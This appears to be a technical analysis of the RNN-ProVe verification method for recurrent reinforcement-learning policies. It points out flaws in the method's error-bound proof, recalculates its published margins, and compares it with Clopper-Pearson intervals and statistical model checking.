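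The group's more recent work on safety certificates avoids the feasibility problem because the controller's full state is known, so there is no hidden state to reconstruct. Clement and colleagues used such a certificate on a small racing car. Before each action, a filter predicts the car's next state and switches to a backup controller if that state lies outside the certified region. The car completed its test runs on a real track without violating the safety constraints. The filter's safety proof assumes that a learned model of the car under the backup controller is exact throughout the certified region.

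Marzari also has a three-year grant of about €350,000 from the Austrian Science Fund for probabilistic verification of sequential decisions, with Marchesini as a collaborator. The main application in the project description, Marzari's *PROVE-IT*, is energy systems. Power grids have continuous quantities such as voltage and load, so applying RNN-ProVe to them would first require one of the extensions to continuous environments.

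## What does the RNN-ProVe guarantee prove?

Marzari and Marchesini present RNN-ProVe as a solution to approximate #RNN-Verification, with confidence 1 − δ that the error is at most a fraction ε of the volume of H. Their proof correctly handles the error from random sampling, but not the error from the feasibility classifier. The counterexample, repairs and recalculated margins that follow are not in the paper.

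### The theorem and its proof

The theorem divides the total error into three parts:

ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

Here ê is the share of a held-out validation set that the classifier labels wrongly. The term ε_clf allows for the difference between this measured share and the classifier's true error rate, and ε_ver allows for the sampling error in the violation rate. The permitted failure probability δ is likewise the sum of δ_clf and δ_ver. Hoeffding's inequality then sets the number of validation examples, M, and the number of accepted hidden states, N:

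M ≥ ln(2/δ_clf) / (2ε_clf²) and N ≥ ln(2/δ_ver) / (2ε_ver²)

The algorithm returns V = p̂ · Vol(H), where p̂ is the share of accepted states that cause a violation.

The proof compares p̂ with the true value p* = Vol(Γ)/Vol(H) by way of a third number, p_C, the violation rate over the whole region that the classifier accepts:

|p̂ − p*| ≤ |p̂ − p_C| + |p_C − p*|

The first term is at most ε_ver, except with probability δ_ver, because p̂ is the average of N independent yes/no tests with mean p_C. According to the proof, the second term is at most ê + ε_clf, except with probability δ_clf. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these limits fails is at most δ_ver + δ_clf = δ. When both limits hold, together they give the bound ε.

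The paper's worked example uses 99.9% confidence, a margin of five percentage points, and a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time. The classifier's error takes up one point of the margin, leaving two points for each of the other two terms. Splitting δ = 0.001 equally between those terms gives ln(4000)/0.0008, or 10,368 samples for each. Marzari and Marchesini print 10,362, next to a formula containing ln(2000), which would give 9,502, but the slip makes no practical difference.

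The size of the validation set matters more, and the paper doesn't report it. All six margins for the navigation tasks fit the formula if M equals N in every run. In the larger run on the 16×16 grid, for example, the classifier's measured error contributes 1.64 percentage points and the other two terms contribute 0.49 each, for a total of 2.61. But N rises tenfold when RNN-ProVe draws ten times as many candidates, while the validation set grows only if someone collects more data. If the validation set had only the 12,775 examples that the smaller run requires, the margin for the larger run would be 3.66 points.

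### A fraction of what?

The estimate p̂ is a fraction of the accepted states, whereas p* is a fraction of the whole box H. Suppose H is the interval from 0 to 1, the feasible states are those from 0 to 0.1, and the policy violates the requirement at every hidden state. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the feasible states, so ê = 0, and p̂ = 1 in every run. RNN-ProVe therefore returns a violating volume of 1, but the true volume is 0.1. According to the theorem, the error should shrink towards zero as the number of samples increases, but here it is always 0.9. The proof is wrong to claim that |p_C − p*| is at most ê + ε_clf.

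The same thing happens with the published figures. On the 8×8 grid, the classifier accepted about 11% of the candidates, and 13.37% of those caused violations, so violations make up about 1.5% of H. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes, reporting 13.37% of the box as the violating volume overstates it by almost 12 percentage points, far more than the stated margin of 1.05 points. On the 16×16 grid, the discrepancy is only 0.7 points, within the stated margin, because the violation rate is so low.

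One repair is to divide the number of violations by the number of all candidates, instead of only the accepted ones. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of the box, the violating volume it finds is then wrong by at most e, because misclassifying a point only affects whether that point is counted. The theorem then holds for H, provided that ê measures the error over H. The sampling error also falls, to about 0.17 percentage points for a million candidates, because the rejected candidates now count as samples.

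However, few engineers would ask for a share of the box, because that share depends on how much empty space the box contains. The 13.37% figure is at least meant to describe the states that the agent can be in.

### Small errors in a large box

To keep that figure, the theorem has to compare it with the violation rate over the feasible states. These need a positive volume, which H* doesn't have, so let R be some thicker region that the classifier is supposed to recognise. Let a be the accepted share of the box and e the share on which the classifier is wrong. The violation rate over the accepted region then differs from the rate over R by at most

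e / a.

For instance, suppose the classifier accepts 100 of 1,000 random points and mislabels ten, an error rate of only 1%. If the ten are infeasible points that it accepted, and they are the only accepted points that cause violations, the estimate is 10% when the true rate is zero.

The corrected margin is therefore (ê + ε_clf)/a + ε_ver. The table gives this margin for the runs with a million candidates. The calculation still assumes that M equals N, takes ê as the error over the box, and ignores the small uncertainty in a.

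| Navigation task | Estimate | Accepted share of H | Stated margin (points) | Corrected margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1.42% | 12.7% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 8×8 | 13.37% | 11.0% | 1.05 | 5.3 |
| 16×16 | 0.79% | 12.7% | 2.61 | 17.2 |

On the 16×16 grid, the classifier's measured error of 1.64% accounts for about 13 percentage points of the margin, and more sampling would not reduce that. The margin would be as small as the 0.79% estimate only if the classifier were wrong on less than 0.1% of the box. On the two smaller grids, most of the margin comes from ε_clf, so a larger validation set would reduce it. The rate on the 8×8 grid is still high after this correction, since even the lower end of the interval is about 8%.

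The correction gets larger as the feasible region R takes up less of the box. If R fills 1/4,096 of the box, a classifier that rejects every state is right 99.98% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. Two better measures are α, the share of accepted states that are infeasible, and β, the share of feasible states that the classifier rejects. The violation rates over the accepted region and over R differ by at most the larger of α and β, however small R is.

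### Where the classifier's error was measured

So far ê has stood for the error over the whole box, but Marzari and Marchesini measured it on held-out examples from their own data set. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't bound the error on points from a different source. The classifier for the 4×4 grid was wrong on 0.03% of the held-out examples but accepted 12.7% of random points. If R filled only 1% of the box, at least 11.7% of random points would be wrongly accepted, while ê would still be 0.03%.

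The problem is worse if R is H* itself. H* has zero volume, so practically every random point the classifier accepts is an error. Then e equals a, and the corrected margin is at least 100 percentage points, which allows any violation rate. A valid theorem must define R before anyone can measure how well the classifier recognises it.

Domain adaptation theory studies classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes bounds with three terms: the error on the original data, a measure of how far the two kinds of data differ, and the error of the best classifier for both together. A common measure of the difference is how well a classifier can tell the two kinds apart. If the held-out examples are mostly vectors from real histories, this measure will be large, because RNN-ProVe works only if a classifier can distinguish such vectors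 from random points. These bounds are therefore unlikely to repair the proof.

Research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those in the training data, does not necessarily rule out a feasibility classifier. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that the task is impossible to learn in several settings, but also finds conditions that make it possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the No Free Lunch theorem (roughly, that no learning method succeeds on every problem) to this task.

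But in that research the unfamiliar inputs come from an unknown source and appear only after training. RNN-ProVe draws them itself, uniformly from H, and can include any number of them in the training and validation sets. It lacks the correct labels, because deciding whether a random point belongs to R may require a search through the possible histories, which is practical only for small problems. Marzari and Marchesini had an exact oracle for the 4×4 grid. If that oracle works on individual hidden states, they could have applied it to all 127,359 accepted points and measured α directly, but they report no such test.

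Another problem is that the error rate ê is measured over all the cells of the grid together, whereas each certificate is for one cell. The 16×16 grid has about 205 cells without obstacles. If all of them occur equally often, a classifier that is wrong about every vector in three cells and right everywhere else has an error rate of about 1.5%. This is lower than the measured 1.64%, but the certificates for those three cells would be worthless. Validating the classifier separately in each cell that someone wants to verify would fix this.

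Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent examples, but hidden states from the same episode resemble each other. If the validation data came from a fifth of the 1,000 stored episodes and each episode counted as one observation, ε_clf would be 12 percentage points instead of about half a point.

States recorded early in training may also be out of date. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, calls this problem "recurrent state staleness". High accuracy on such records may describe only an earlier version of the network.

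### What the samples do establish

The sound part of the proof, the bound on |p̂ − p_C|, supports a certificate that doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. The published rates for the 16×16 grid are averages over ten policies. If the figures had instead come from a single policy in a single cell, the certificate would be that, with 99% confidence, between 0.33% and 1.25% of the hidden states this classifier accepts for this cell cause a violation.

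The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures, narrows the range further. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend it in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, it needs at most 9,701 samples, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's formula. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. The improvement is largest for rates near 0% or 100%. In the 16×16 example, the range shrinks to between 0.73% and 0.86%.

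This certificate rules out a violation rate of zero. The published one does not, because its margin of 2.61 points is larger than its estimate of 0.79%. But this certificate applies to accepted states, and some or all of those that cause violations may be infeasible. In the 16×16 run, about 1,000 accepted points caused violations, and each is a confirmed fault in the policy only once someone finds a history that leads to it. Replaying one such history in the simulator would prove that the true rate is above zero.

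A certificate about feasible states would have to include the region R, the cell, and upper limits on α and β from independent tests. These would support the claim that the violation rate over R differs from p̂ by at most ε_ver plus the larger of the two limits.

A guarantee for the whole map of violations would also have to allow for the number of free cells, which is about 51 on the 8×8 grid. If each cell has its own 99% certificate, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 51%. Dividing δ by 51 restores 99% confidence in the whole map but requires about three quarters more samples per cell by Hoeffding's formula.

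### Running the policy instead

RNN-ProVe's estimate doesn't account for how often each hidden state occurs, so even with a perfect classifier it would not be the network's failure rate in use. In the earlier example with four routes, the estimate would be 75% and the failure rate 3%.

In software testing, a system's operational profile is the pattern of inputs it receives in use. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) explains that random tests support conclusions about failures after deployment if they follow an accurate profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides a classifier's input space into small cells, estimates the classifier's reliability in each, and weights the estimates by how often inputs fall in each cell. One could weight RNN-ProVe's accepted states the same way, but finding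 the weights requires running the policy many times, and those runs already show how often it fails.

Counting failures in simulated runs is called statistical model checking. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version by Gros and colleagues in which a neural network chooses the actions in an executable model of the environment. *CORE-RL* (2026) computes Clopper–Pearson intervals for the failure probability of a policy whose inner workings are unknown. It draws the starting state and all the noise independently for each episode, so the episodes are independent trials.

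Suppose that a recurrent policy collides in 79 of 10,000 such episodes. The failure rate is 0.79%, and the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.58% to 1.05%. Hoeffding's margin would be 1.6 points, too wide to exclude zero. The policy produces each hidden state by its own updates from a real history, so the test needs no feasibility classifier, and none of the objections about R, α and β apply. The result also covers whole episodes, including collisions that follow from a bad move several steps earlier. The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance because, as Budde and colleagues point out, sampling until the interval looks narrow enough can make the true confidence lower than the stated one.

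A failure rate measured by direct runs holds only for this policy and the noise in the simulator. Marzari and colleagues stress in their survey that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters, so even a small amount of retraining calls for new runs. Direct runs also produce few examples of rare histories. If the agent reaches a cell in 1% of episodes and arrives by a detour 3% of the time, 10,000 episodes contain about three such arrivals. RNN-ProVe aims to examine the states that ordinary runs seldom produce.

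A tester can reach many of those states without a classifier by replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones. The network updates its hidden state as usual, and the policy takes back control when the agent reaches the cell. Each resulting hidden state comes from a real history whose probability follows from the rule for the random moves, so the violation rate would refer to a distribution that anyone could reproduce. RNN-ProVe would still be faster per sample once its classifier is trained.

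### Which dependencies are unavoidable?

Marzari and Marchesini call the dependence on training coverage and classifier accuracy "unavoidable in data-driven settings" and write that the guarantees characterise it through bounded error and high confidence.

The first half of this reply is fair for routes that never occurred during training. A validation set from the same records lacks the same routes, so without a model of the environment, nobody can tell from the data what is missing. But the second half doesn't follow, because ê cannot measure the effect of histories that are absent from the validation set.

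The reply does not affect the confusion between a share of the accepted states and a share of H, or the missing division by a. Both are mathematical mistakes that a corrected theorem would fix without new data. Measuring the classifier's error on random points from H is harder. Anyone can draw the points, but labelling them takes an oracle, so the error can be measured on small grids but perhaps not on large ones.

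An engineer can partly measure the dependence on coverage by running the final policy in new episodes and checking how often the classifier rejects a hidden state that has just occurred. If it rejects none in 1,000 independent arrivals at a cell, then with 99% confidence it would reject fewer than 0.46% of future arrivals under the same conditions. This gives an upper bound on β, with each state weighted by how often it occurs. No comparable test exists for α, because infeasible states never occur in a run.
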